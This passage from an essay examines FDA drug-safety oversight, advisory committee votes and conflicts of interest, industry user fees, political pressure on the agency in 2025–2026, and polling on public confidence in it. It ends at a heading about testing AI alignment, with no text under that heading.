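Drug safety monitoring was also short of money. According to Steinzor and Clune, the share of the drug center's budget spent on reviewing new drugs rose from 53% in 1992 to 74% in 2002, after Congress introduced industry fees to speed up reviews. The Office of Drug Safety got 6% in 2002. The FDA relied on companies to do further studies after approval, but in 2005 it reported that they had not started nearly 70% of the roughly 1,200 studies they had promised. Some of these may not have been due yet, but the agency had little power to punish delay.

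BioWorld reports that Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA office that reviewed new drugs, defended the system to senators. She told them that the agency withdrew drugs for safety reasons no more often than before the fees, although reviews had become more than a year faster. This is some evidence against the charge that faster reviews let more dangerous drugs through, but an agency that was slow to notice harm would also withdraw few drugs.

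The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, to examine the problem. Its 2006 report recommended giving safety staff joint authority over drugs already on sale and marking new drugs with a symbol for their first two years. The symbol would have been a simple way to tell patients that approval does not settle a drug's safety, but Congress did not require it.

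Congress addressed the agency's lack of power in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which let the FDA require a company to study a serious risk after approval, order label changes when new dangers emerged, and fine companies that refused. The act also required the agency to build a system for searching the health records of 100 million patients. With these powers, the FDA could have ordered a heart warning for Vioxx and a trial to test the naproxen theory, but only if its managers had thought there was a problem.

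Required studies can still run late, as many of the confirmatory trials for accelerated approvals have. A company seeking approval has a strong reason to finish a trial quickly, but once the drug is selling, a bad result can take it off the market. The FDA's newer power to require that a confirmatory trial start before approval may prevent delays better than fines do, because the agency can still refuse approval if the company doesn't comply.

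## Public advisory committee meetings

The FDA negotiated the heart warning on the Vioxx label with Merck in private, so outsiders could not see the agency give way. For some decisions, the FDA consults an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that discusses a product in public and often votes on it. These meetings are one of the few chances the public has to watch experts argue about a drug before the FDA decides whether to approve it.

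### How a meeting works

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the two that review opioid painkillers. Each has 11 core voting members, including one who represents consumers. The rest are experts in subjects such as anesthesiology, epidemiology and drug safety. Each committee may also have an industry representative, who can't vote. Members serve for up to four years, and the FDA can add temporary members for a single meeting when it needs people who know a particular disease.

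Before the meeting, the FDA posts briefing papers that set out its staff's view of the evidence, sometimes bluntly. Papers posted in July 2026 on RP1, Replimune's melanoma treatment, suggested that the company's statistical method had exaggerated how many patients responded, and Replimune's shares fell by about 38%, according to Carey in *Replimune’s rollercoaster*.

At the meeting, the company and the FDA's staff each present their analysis, and committee members question them. Members of the public, often including patients and advocacy groups, can also speak. The committee then discusses questions from the FDA and usually votes on at least one. For example, the FDA may ask whether a trial shows that a drug works, or whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA considers the committee's advice but doesn't have to follow it.

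If committee members announce their votes in turn, earlier votes may influence later ones, and by Goldman's arithmetic a vote that merely repeats another adds no evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* recommends ending sequential voting.

A patient who can't evaluate a clinical trial can still see from a meeting whether the outside experts agree with the FDA's staff, and whether the company has an answer to an obvious objection. If the FDA later rejects the committee's advice, she can look for the agency's reasons. She doesn't have to watch the meeting, because journalists report on the important ones and there is a public transcript.

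Goldman warned, though, that polished replies may only show good coaching. Companies pay a lot for that coaching. Sydnexis, which was developing an eye drug, said it had spent millions on consultants, mock meetings and other preparations for a meeting that the FDA then canceled.

Public testimony has a similar problem. GAO counted 137 presentations by members of the public at 17 meetings of the opioid committees. In 109 of them, the speakers said whether they had a relevant financial interest. Most said they had none, but several said the drug's maker had paid for their travel or asked them to speak. The FDA encourages these disclosures but doesn't require them, so the audience can't tell whether the speakers in the other 28 presentations had anything to disclose.

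### The vote to bring back Vioxx

In February 2005, five months after Merck withdrew Vioxx, two FDA committees met jointly for three days to consider the drug and similar painkillers. They voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return. They also voted 17 to 13, with two abstentions, to keep Pfizer's Bextra on the market.

A week later, the *New York Times* reported that 10 of the 32 voters had recently consulted for the drugs' makers. Those 10 had voted 9 to 1 in favor of Vioxx, while the other 22 had voted 14 to 8 against it.

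Suppose each member is right 60% of the time and judges independently, and a listener starts at even odds. Each vote in favor then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. A 17 to 15 vote leaves the listener 69% confident that Vioxx should return. If she ignores the ten members with company ties, the remaining 8 to 14 vote leaves her only 8% confident. It is still important to know who was voting, though the real difference should be smaller, because the members' judgments were not independent after they had all read the same papers and heard the same presentations.

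This doesn't prove that the companies bought the result, because the ten might have voted the same way without the money. A company may prefer to hire experts who already like its drugs, and doctors who treat a lot of arthritis may both consult for painkiller makers and see more value in having another painkiller. But choosing other people probably would have changed the result. If ten replacements had split in the same proportions as the remaining 22, the vote would have been about 20 to 12 against Vioxx.

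In April the FDA went against both votes. In this case the agency was more cautious than its advisers, and it agreed with the members who had no ties to the companies.

Conflicts of interest may rarely decide a vote. Peter Lurie, who later became an associate FDA commissioner, and colleagues (2006) studied drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that excluding members with conflicts would have made most votes less favorable to the drug but would not have changed which side had the majority. Conflicts are most likely to change the outcome when the other members are closely divided, which is also when the FDA most needs advice.

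### How the FDA handles conflicts of interest

Before each meeting, members must now report their relevant investments, contracts, grants and relationships, as well as the financial interests of their spouses and dependent children. If the FDA finds a financial conflict, it can exclude the member. It can instead grant a waiver if it judges that the interest is too small to matter or that it needs the member's expertise badly enough. It must publish the details of the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

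The FDA uses a different procedure for members whose relationships, such as a close one with someone at the company, might make people doubt their impartiality. It can authorize them to take part too, but it doesn't publish these authorizations. FDA officials told GAO that federal ethics rules generally prohibit publishing them.

The opioid committees met 17 times from June 2018 to May 2025, and the FDA sent 496 invitations to members. Members sat out 15 times because of a conflict of interest. The FDA granted seven authorizations and one waiver, which went to a member who owned stock worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two competing firms. Over a similar period, it granted 24 waivers to members of its cancer drug committee. Across the agency, waivers covered at most about 4% of participants in any year from 2015 to 2024.

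These low numbers could mean either that few members had conflicts or that the FDA rarely counted an interest as one. The agency used to publish a ten-step method for deciding this, but withdrew it in 2019 because it planned an update. In March 2026, GAO found that the FDA still had not published a replacement, more than 13 years after a law required new guidance. The FDA also had not told the public how it was making these decisions in the meantime, or how it judges the interests of guest speakers. Its parent department accepted GAO's recommendations to publish all of this.

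### Aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA overruling a committee is aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis predicted that they would fail. It then analyzed a larger set of data. In one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial still showed no benefit.

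The committee met in November 2020. The FDA's briefing papers, unusually, combined the agency's views with Biogen's. They were mostly favorable but included a dissent by the FDA's own statistician. The agency asked whether the successful trial, considered on its own, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight no, and two were uncertain. The agency then asked whether that trial could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, given everything else the members had seen. Nobody voted yes, ten voted no, and one was uncertain.

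In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway. It granted accelerated approval on the grounds that the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. At the meeting, an FDA official had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness, so the committee never voted on the FDA's eventual basis for approval. Three members resigned in protest.

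Meeting in public did not stop the FDA from approving a drug its advisers thought unproven. But it let even a patient who knew nothing about amyloid see that no committee member had accepted the trial as primary evidence, and that the agency had changed its argument afterward. Some large hospitals refused to give the drug, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in studies. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug. It is hard to say how much the committee's vote contributed, because the drug's high price and mixed results would have caused trouble even without a meeting.

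### How often the FDA follows the vote

Aducanumab was unusual, but the FDA departs from its committees fairly often. Zhang and colleagues (2019) examined votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency disagreed with 22% of the recommendations. In about three quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee, as it was with Vioxx. But a 2023 study cited in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* found that the FDA agreed with 97% of "yes" votes and only 67% of "no" votes, which would make it more lenient than its committees. The two studies covered different periods, and they may also have differed in how they counted drugs that the FDA first refused and later approved.

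High agreement doesn't show that the committees influence the FDA. Both look at the same evidence, so they would often agree even if the agency ignored the vote. The FDA also chooses the questions, which gives it some control over the answers.

The agreement rate appeared to drop in 2025. According to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, the investment bank Jefferies found that the FDA went against three of that year's seven votes, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. The agency approved drugs from UroGen and GSK after negative votes and rejected one from Seikagaku after a positive vote.

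Three departures in seven votes are weak evidence of a change. If the FDA still departed from 16% of votes on average, it would depart from at least three of seven about 9% of the time. The number of meetings is stronger evidence.

### The decline in meetings

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FDA referred 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. Most of the decline therefore happened well before the current administration took office.

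The number of meetings then fell sharply in 2025. In *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, Lawrence (2026) counted 29 meetings in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. These figures include committees on subjects other than drugs, which helps explain why Jefferies counted only seven in 2025. Genevieve Kanter, who studies public policy at the University of Southern California, calculated that meetings about drugs fell by 72% that year.

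Some of this was disorganization. In April 2025 the government fired most of the staff who knew how to run the meetings. When the cancer drug committee met in May, a hiring freeze had kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members who knew the diseases under review. An insider told BioSpace that the result was "absolute chaos".

But the FDA's leaders also wanted fewer meetings. George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug center, said in September 2025 that meetings on individual drugs were "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". He wanted committees to consider general questions instead, such as which outcomes to measure in trials for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In March 2026 another senior official, speaking anonymously to reporters, called the committees costly and slow. He added that members "do not do their homework" and that some might have conflicts of interest.

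Tidmarsh's suggestion has some merit. If experts settle how to test drugs for a disease before any company's product depends on the answer, their advice is easier to trust, and it helps every company working on that disease. But patients would not learn from that advice whether a particular drug had passed a good test.

Tidmarsh also argued that meetings had become redundant because the FDA had started publishing its rejection letters, which explain to a company why the agency declined to approve its product. The public used to have to request these letters under the Freedom of Information Act, but in September 2025 the FDA released 89 of them and said it would publish new ones as it sent them.

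Critics of the cuts generally welcomed the letters but did not accept them as a substitute for meetings. Lurie pointed out that a letter explains a decision the FDA has already made, whereas at a meeting the agency seeks advice before deciding. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2025), published in the consumer group Public Citizen's Worst Pills, Best Pills News, adds that the letters contain only the FDA's thinking, not that of outside experts. The FDA also sends them only when it turns a product down. It approved aducanumab, so no rejection letter would have told the public about the doubts. The agency does publish its reviews of approved drugs, but only after the decision.

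Meetings take time and money, so the objection about cost is harder to dismiss. But several companies publicly asked for one, and at least three said that the FDA told them to prepare for a meeting and then changed its mind. Robert Califf, the former FDA commissioner, thinks the meetings are worth the trouble because agency staff learn what other experts think before making a final decision. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, says the experts may ask questions that neither the company nor the agency has considered.

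Richard Pazdur, who had led the agency's work on cancer drugs, told Lawrence that meetings were especially important when politicians might be influencing decisions. This seems right, because if officials overrule their scientists in private, the public may never know, but after a public meeting they have to do it in front of people who have seen the evidence. Martin Makary, the commissioner who oversaw the cuts, made a similar argument in 2022, before he joined the FDA. He called it "a slap in the face to science" when the agency authorized Covid boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting its vaccine committee.

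As commissioner, Makary also held public meetings that the FDA called expert panels. One covered hormone treatment for menopause, and another covered antidepressant use in pregnancy. FDA leaders chose the panelists, and the usual rules for advisory committees did not apply. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the nonprofit National Center for Health Research, attended the hormone panel. She said that the public had no chance to review the materials or comment on them, and that Makary had filled the panel with people who agreed with him. Because nobody was there to disagree, a layperson watching could easily have mistaken the panel's view for a scientific consensus.

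### The meetings resume

On April 30, 2026, the FDA held its first committee meetings on drug applications since July 2025, to discuss two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* quotes a consultant who doubted the change would last, because some agency leaders were still skeptical of the committees and few independent experts were available. But more meetings followed. In June, a committee unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had earlier refused to review (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*).

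In July another committee considered RP1, the melanoma treatment whose briefing papers had sent Replimune's shares down. The FDA had already rejected it twice. Its scientists argued that the main trial had not clearly shown that the treatment worked, and that the company's survival analysis could not be interpreted. *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the committee disagreed, voting 10 to 3 that the results were meaningful.

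A week later, the FDA gave the treatment accelerated approval. *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* (Gardner, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the patients in the trial responded, and that the trial had no comparison group. A larger trial should have results in late 2027. Outsiders will then be able to check the prediction recorded at the meeting, and Goldman thinks this is the kind of track record laypeople can use best. If the larger trial fails, the FDA's scientists will look better than the committee.

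The committee on pharmacy compounding, the mixing of custom medicines for individual patients, also met in July. It considered seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that sellers promote for healing injuries and losing weight. The FDA was deciding whether pharmacies could use the peptides in custom medicines, not whether to approve them as drugs. FDA staff had posted papers advising against allowing this use for lack of evidence, according to NPR's *FDA scientists flag concerns with peptides, the trendy molecules RFK Jr. supports* (2026). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, wanted looser rules.

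Earlier members of this committee were mostly academics, and they had voted against a series of peptides. ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026) found that more than half a dozen of the new panelists ran clinics, pharmacies or online businesses specializing in peptides. One charged $500 for a consultation about peptides and hormones. FDA staff raised concerns internally about these conflicts of interest, according to *This Week at FDA*, RAPS's newsletter for drug regulation professionals.

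Fidler (2026) reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the committee supported four of the peptides by narrow majorities on the first day. It eventually backed six of the seven, according to Schwitzer (2026) in *The perplexing promotion of peptides*.

The FDA's leaders had criticized advisory committees because some members had ties to industry, but the agency then appointed people who sold the products under review. The panel's vote for peptides deserves much less weight than the vote on RP1. But the FDA had to publish the list of members and its scientists' objections before the meeting, so journalists could warn people. That is an advantage over a private decision if the warning reaches people who would otherwise hear only that "an FDA panel" backed peptides.

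On September 30 the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new committee members and consumer representatives, and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work. Earlier in the year, three officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new members, a job career staff used to handle. The agency's leadership has changed again since the search began, so it is too early to know what kind of experts the search will produce. Gardner (2026) reported the latest appointment on December 1 in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*.

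### Whether openness raises trust

People who work with the FDA often say that public meetings make its decisions more credible. One drug company executive told BioSpace that the meetings provide a "vital social license". But a meeting also shows the public that experts disagree, which could make people trust the agency less.

Suppose the FDA approves 100 drugs, 80 on strong evidence and 20 on weak evidence, regardless of how an advisory committee votes. The committee votes for 90% of the drugs with strong evidence and 30% of those with weak evidence.

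| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | Share with strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approved drugs | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Committee voted yes | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| Committee voted no | 8 | 14 | 36% |

A patient who knows only that the FDA approved a drug should be 80% confident that it has strong evidence behind it. If she also knows the vote, she should be 92% confident in some drugs and 36% confident in others. Her average confidence across all 100 drugs is still 80%, but the votes help her place more trust in the drugs that are more likely to have strong evidence.

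On average, openness should raise people's confidence in the FDA if they started out too suspicious and lower it if they started out too trusting. Surveys suggest that many Americans are too trusting in at least one respect, because they overestimate how well approved drugs work. Seeing experts argue about a small benefit might well reduce their trust, but it would also make their beliefs more accurate.

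Public meetings could also make the FDA more careful, because its officials know that outsiders will examine their reasoning. In the example, this might raise the number of approvals with strong evidence from 80 to 85, which would give people good reason to trust the agency more. This effect is plausible, but the agreement rates can't show whether it happens.

People who hear only about the committee meetings may also overestimate how much experts disagree about drugs, because the FDA mostly sends difficult cases to committees. This bias has probably grown as the share of drugs that go to a committee has shrunk.

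There is very little direct evidence on how the meetings affect public trust. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former committee members, and 87% gave voting the highest rating for importance. It also cites a survey of more than 400 members in which 95% wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of products. These results show that members value their votes, but don't show how the votes affect anyone else. The polls taken after the Vioxx withdrawal measured confidence in the FDA in general, not the effect of the meetings.

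A randomized experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers could tell some people only that the FDA had approved a drug, and tell others the committee's vote as well. To distinguish warranted trust from merely high trust, they would have to include some drugs with strong evidence and some with weak evidence, and check whether knowing the votes helped people tell them apart.

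## Independence from drug companies and politicians

Public meetings make it harder for officials to overrule the FDA's scientists unnoticed, but they don't remove the pressure to do so. An agency is independent if it would reach the same verdict on a product regardless of who gained or lost. If two companies submitted identical evidence for similar drugs, and one had friends in the White House, an independent agency would approve both drugs or refuse both.

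The FDA can be independent while still talking to drug companies and answering to elected politicians. Its staff meet companies to discuss their trials, which probably makes the trials better. Congress writes the standard of proof, and the president nominates a commissioner whom the Senate must confirm. The agency remains independent if a president persuades Congress to loosen the standard for every drug, but not if the president tells the commissioner to approve a particular one.

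In the earlier example, an agency approves 90% of good drugs and 10% of bad ones, and nine in ten approved drugs are good. If somebody powerful gets one in five candidates approved whatever the evidence, and those candidates are chosen without regard to quality, the agency approves 92% of good drugs and 28% of bad ones. Only 77% of approved drugs are then good. Patients who can't tell which drugs were approved this way have to trust all approved drugs less.

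Pressure to refuse drugs has a different effect. If somebody powerful blocks one candidate in five, nine in ten approved drugs are still good, but the agency approves only 72% of the good candidates.

### Fees from the companies

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of reviewing their products. In return, the FDA commits to goals such as finishing reviews on time. Fees covered 7% of the drug review program's costs in fiscal 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By fiscal 2025 they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

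Drug companies pay the FDA to review their applications. RAPS gives the fee for an application with clinical data as $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. The company owes it on submission, so the FDA doesn't earn more from that fee by approving the drug, even though the arrangement looks like a company paying its own judge.

Companies pay an annual fee of just over $400,000 for each eligible approved product, and these payments are meant to supply 80% of the FDA's fee revenue. A formula in the law determines how much the agency should collect in total each year, and the agency sets its fees to reach that target. An extra approved drug should therefore mostly lower the fee per product rather than bring the agency more money.

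The companies have more influence as a group. The fee program expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with industry. Congress has generally accepted the results unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. The current program ends on September 30, 2027, and if Congress doesn't renew it, the FDA will lose the authority to collect the fees. This makes it hard for the agency to abandon the negotiations. It could treat companies impartially and still agree to rules that suit all of them.

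Review deadlines are the best-studied example. The FDA first aimed to act on applications within 12 months, and a 1997 law cut this to 10, according to the Harvard News Office (2008). Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA's decisions cluster just before the deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline more often had later safety problems, such as market withdrawals and severe warnings.

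Haste is a plausible explanation, because drugs approved just before a deadline did worse than drugs that took longer to review, even though the difficult cases might be expected to take longest and cause the most trouble later. Still, nobody assigned drugs to early or late approval at random. Reviewers may work hardest to finish the drugs that many patients are waiting for, and rare side effects are more likely to appear when a drug is widely used. Deadlines also apply to every company and still let the FDA reject a drug, so this is evidence that the fees made reviews faster and somewhat less careful, not that they bought favorable verdicts.

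The faster reviews were valuable. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade group, argues that the fees largely eliminated the "drug lag" and that the United States is now routinely among the first countries to approve new medicines. BIO has an obvious interest in saying so, but the estimate that faster reviews raised consumer welfare by at least $5 billion supports its conclusion. Fees and taxes together paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff in fiscal 2025. Congress has also let the FDA spend fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, which the original program didn't allow. This partly answers Graham's complaint after Vioxx that the agency neglected drugs once it had approved them.

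Ending the fees could also make the agency more dependent on politicians. Congress would have to find about $1.4 billion a year from taxes to keep the same staff, and could threaten to withhold it after an unpopular decision. It already has some of this power, because it must authorize spending the fees each year. *Yale experts urge reforming* (Hayes, 2025) reports that health policy experts at Yale recommend keeping the fees but involving the public more. That seems sensible, particularly in the negotiations over deadlines, since patients are harmed if reviews are too slow or too hasty.

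### Jobs after the FDA

Staff who hope to work in industry may have a more personal reason to please companies. In February 2026, RAPS reported that a former top FDA official had joined AdvaMed, the medical device industry's lobbying group. Vinay Prasad, who later ran the FDA's vaccine center, coauthored a 2016 study of FDA reviewers of cancer and blood disease drugs. More than half of the reviewers who had left the agency went on to work for or advise drug companies.

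We can't tell from that whether the prospect of a job changed any verdicts. A reviewer might go easy on a possible employer. But companies also want people who can find the weaknesses in an application before the FDA does, and a reviewer could show that skill by being strict. Most employers of people who know how to evaluate drugs are drug companies, so many reviewers would end up there even if none had ever favored a company.

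A better test would compare how reviewers treated the companies that later hired them with how their colleagues treated similar products from the same companies. Even that test would miss reviewers who were lenient toward the whole industry because they might want a job in it later. A long ban on industry jobs would reduce this temptation, but it would also discourage good scientists from joining the agency.

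### Political pressure during the pandemic

In a public health emergency, the FDA can authorize a product without approving it. The agency only has to find that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for certain patients hospitalized with Covid-19. President Trump had been promoting the drug for more than a week, and no good randomized trial supported its use. The FDA withdrew the authorization on June 15, after a large British trial found that the drug did not reduce deaths.

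The FDA corrected this mistake in 11 weeks, much faster than it acted on Vioxx. It is unclear whether it would have authorized an equally unproven drug that no president had praised. Doctors were desperate for treatments, and the legal standard was low enough that the agency could have authorized the drug in good faith. But the public had good reason to suspect political pressure, and the agency couldn't easily prove there was none.

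The FDA handled the first Covid vaccines better. Trump wanted one before the election on November 3, 2020. The agency's scientists wanted to require companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose, which would make authorization before the election very unlikely. White House officials held up the guidance containing this requirement. In October the FDA published the requirement anyway, in papers for a public advisory committee meeting. It authorized the first vaccine on December 11, the day after its advisers voted for it.

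The two-month rule protected the agency's independence because the FDA set it before anyone knew the main results and applied it to every company. Officials who wanted to favor a particular vaccine would have had to break a published rule. The FDA had no comparable rule for hydroxychloroquine.

### Overruled scientists and departing leaders

The disputes of 2025 and 2026 involved pressure both to delay approvals and to speed them up. In April 2025 Sara Brenner, then a senior FDA official, told the agency's vaccine staff to delay an expected decision on Novavax's Covid vaccine. The FDA approved the vaccine the next month, with restrictions and follow-up requirements that it had not previously imposed. Brenner also helped run a program that sped up the approval of drugs the Trump administration favored. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026)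 reports that Democrats in Congress and outside lawyers questioned whether the program met the agency's scientific and legal standards.

Prasad is harder to classify. He imposed new requirements on Covid vaccines, which Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had long attacked, but he also demanded better evidence for many other products. In July 2025, pressure from biotech executives, patient groups and conservative allies of the president forced him out. He returned less than two weeks later with support from Kennedy and Makary, according to Connecticut Public's *Trump administration's embattled FDA vaccine chief is leaving for the second time* (2026).

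On February 10, 2026, the FDA refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, objecting to the comparison group in one of its studies. Prasad reportedly overruled career staff in making that decision. A week later, the agency accepted an amended application, and Moderna was to run an additional study. Overruling staff isn't always a loss of independence, since a leader may have noticed a real flaw. But the FDA had usually raised such objections during a review, not refused to begin one. Its quick reversal after a public outcry also made it hard to tell which decision was based on the evidence.

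Prasad's dispute with the company uniQure was more clearly about evidence. The FDA asked for a new trial of uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. Some patients in the trial would undergo sham surgery. The company said this request contradicted the agency's earlier advice. A senior FDA official, speaking anonymously to reporters, called the original study "stone cold negative". If that description was fair, the agency was right to resist the company, but attacking a product at a press briefing during its development did not help the agency appear impartial.

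The FDA announced on March 6 that Prasad would leave at the end of April, and biotech shares rose, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Vaccine Chief Vinay Prasad Set to Leave Post Next Month* (2026). Investors may only have expected quicker approvals, so the rise doesn't show whether his decisions were biased.

Makary resigned soon afterward, on May 12, over fruit-flavored e-cigarettes, which are not medicines. He had refused to authorize them because they appeal to young people, but the FDA authorized some on May 6. WDEF's *Marty Makary resigns as FDA commissioner after internal tensions* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the authorization followed pressure from Trump. According to *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure* (Jewett, 2026), people familiar with the matter told the New York Times that Makary felt he could not approve the products in good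 conscience.

These accounts rely largely on anonymous sources, and the FDA judges e-cigarettes under a different law from medicines. But if the accounts are accurate, the White House overrode the commissioner on a particular company's product. That would be much stronger evidence of lost independence than his agreement with the president's general views on regulation.

Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer and friend of Donald Trump Jr., became acting commissioner. In August the president chose Heidi Overton, a White House policy aide trained as a surgeon, as permanent commissioner. At her Senate hearing in September, she called vaccines and the abortion drug mifepristone safe and effective, but declined to say that the president could be wrong (Russo, 2026, *Trump's FDA pick Heidi Overton calls vaccines, mifepristone safe and effective*). The White House dropped her nomination on November 17. Several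 Republican senators had concerns about her positions on abortion, vaccines and vaping (ABC News, 2026, *Trump's pick Heidi Overton dropped as nominee for FDA commissioner*).

On November 30 the administration made Brenner acting commissioner. She had spent the previous months advising Kennedy. An acting head can typically serve for 210 days, and Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, so the president may have to rely on a series of temporary leaders. They probably have less standing to resist the people who appointed them, though they can still make good decisions.

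### Confidence in the FDA since 2021

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania has repeatedly surveyed a national panel about the FDA. It asks how confident people are that the agency is "providing the public with trustworthy information about matters concerning public health". These results come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W30 Confidence in Health Care Providers and Federal Health Agencies Items* (2026):

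| Survey ended | Very or somewhat confident in the FDA | Very confident |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 75% | 28% |
| June 2023 | 76% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 73% | 23% |
| February 2025 | 67% | 18% |
| August 2025 | 63% | 13% |
| February 2026 | 62% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 59% | 11% |

The 2021 question was about preventing and treating Covid, not public health in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center later gave each wording to a random half of its panel and found no significant difference in the answers (*Comparison of Confidence in Custodians of Public Health*, 2026).

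Confidence in the FDA fell by 14 points in the two years to August 2026, far more than sampling error could explain. Whatever caused the fall did not lower trust in all medical advice. In Annenberg's surveys, confidence in people's own doctors and nurses hardly changed, from 88% in September 2024 to 87% in August 2026. Makary suggested in December 2025 that Americans were losing trust in medicine generally, but the study he cited, which was of hospitals and doctors, mostly covered the pandemic.

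People seem to have reacted more to the change of government than to what the FDA did afterward. Six points of the fall in confidence had already happened by February 10, 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration and six weeks before the Senate confirmed Makary. The new leaders had not yet had time to make many decisions. Between February and August 2026, confidence fell only three points, within sampling error, even though Prasad and Makary both left in those months.

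Annenberg asks about information, so a respondent might think the FDA gives bad advice on vaccines but still judges cancer drugs well. KFF has asked about more specific tasks, though it usually combines the FDA with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which issues vaccine recommendations. *The Sad State of Trust in the CDC and FDA* (Altman, 2025) reports that only three in ten people thought the two agencies could act without outside influence. Half of Republicans had "a lot" or "some" confidence in the agencies to ensure that prescription drugs were safe and effective, and a smaller share of Democrats did.

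These figures look much worse than the 77% who were confident in the FDA on drug safety after the Vioxx withdrawal, but the gap doesn't measure a change because KFF's 2005 question was about the FDA alone and offered different answers. KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026) reports that 56% have little or no confidence in the two agencies on childhood vaccine schedules, but this doesn't measure trust in drug approval either.

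### Trust that follows the party in power

Most of the fall in confidence came from Democrats. Between April 2021 and September 2024, 87% to 94% of Democrats were confident in the FDA, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. By August 2025, 65% to 70% were, depending on the agency, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025). Among Republicans, the range was 50% to 66% in the earlier period and 56% to 61% in August 2025. Their confidence in the FDA and CDC had risen since the inauguration, but only by about a quarter as much as Democrats' had fallen.

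KFF found a similar pattern for vaccine information from the FDA. Between 2023 and 2025, trust rose by 10 points among Republicans and fell by 19 among Democrats.

Republicans now trust the CDC more than Democrats do, a reversal from a year earlier. In *One Year In* (2026), from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, Democrats' trust in the agency's recommendations fell from 92% to 34% in a year, while Republicans' rose from 63% to 67%. In Annenberg's 2025 survey, Democrats still had more confidence in the FDA than Republicans did. The CDC's main dispute was over vaccine advice, so its figures are a poor guide to how people view new medicines.

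An approved drug is equally safe for a Democrat and a Republican with the same illness, so a change in the FDA's reliability should have moved both groups' confidence in the same direction. Their confidence moved in opposite directions, so at least one group was probably responding to something other than reliability. The polls can't show which one, or whether either group's original level of confidence was justified.

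Some poll answers may simply express party loyalty. In KFF's 2025 poll, 74% of Republicans trusted Trump to provide reliable information about vaccines, about the same share as trusted their children's pediatrician. People who answer this way may still follow their doctor's advice on what to take.

But lower confidence can also be a reasonable response to new leaders. Hardwig allows laypeople to doubt an expert whom they suspect of bending to pressure, and they needn't wait for a harmful drug to confirm the suspicion. Kennedy's views on vaccines were public long before he took office. A Democrat could therefore have predicted in early 2025 that he would influence the FDA, and the Novavax delay soon gave that prediction some support. Likewise, a Republican who thought the old leaders were too close to drug companies could have had a reason to welcome the new ones.

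People also trust the agencies' career scientists more than their leaders. In February 2026, 67% were confident in career scientists at the FDA, CDC and National Institutes of Health, compared with 43% for the agencies' leaders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (2026). The gap suggests that people haven't lost faith in government science as a whole, and it fits the reports of leaders overruling their reviewers.

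How much trust it is reasonable to lose also depends on the product. A drug that the FDA approved in 2015 did not become more dangerous because the president changed. The recent disputes mostly concerned vaccines, treatments for rare diseases and e-cigarettes, so they give a woman taking a new breast cancer pill less reason for doubt than someone considering a product the White House had promoted. But to judge products separately, she would have to know when leaders had overruled the scientists, and she is less likely to find out now that there are fewer public meetings.

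## Whether alignment can be tested as drugs are tested

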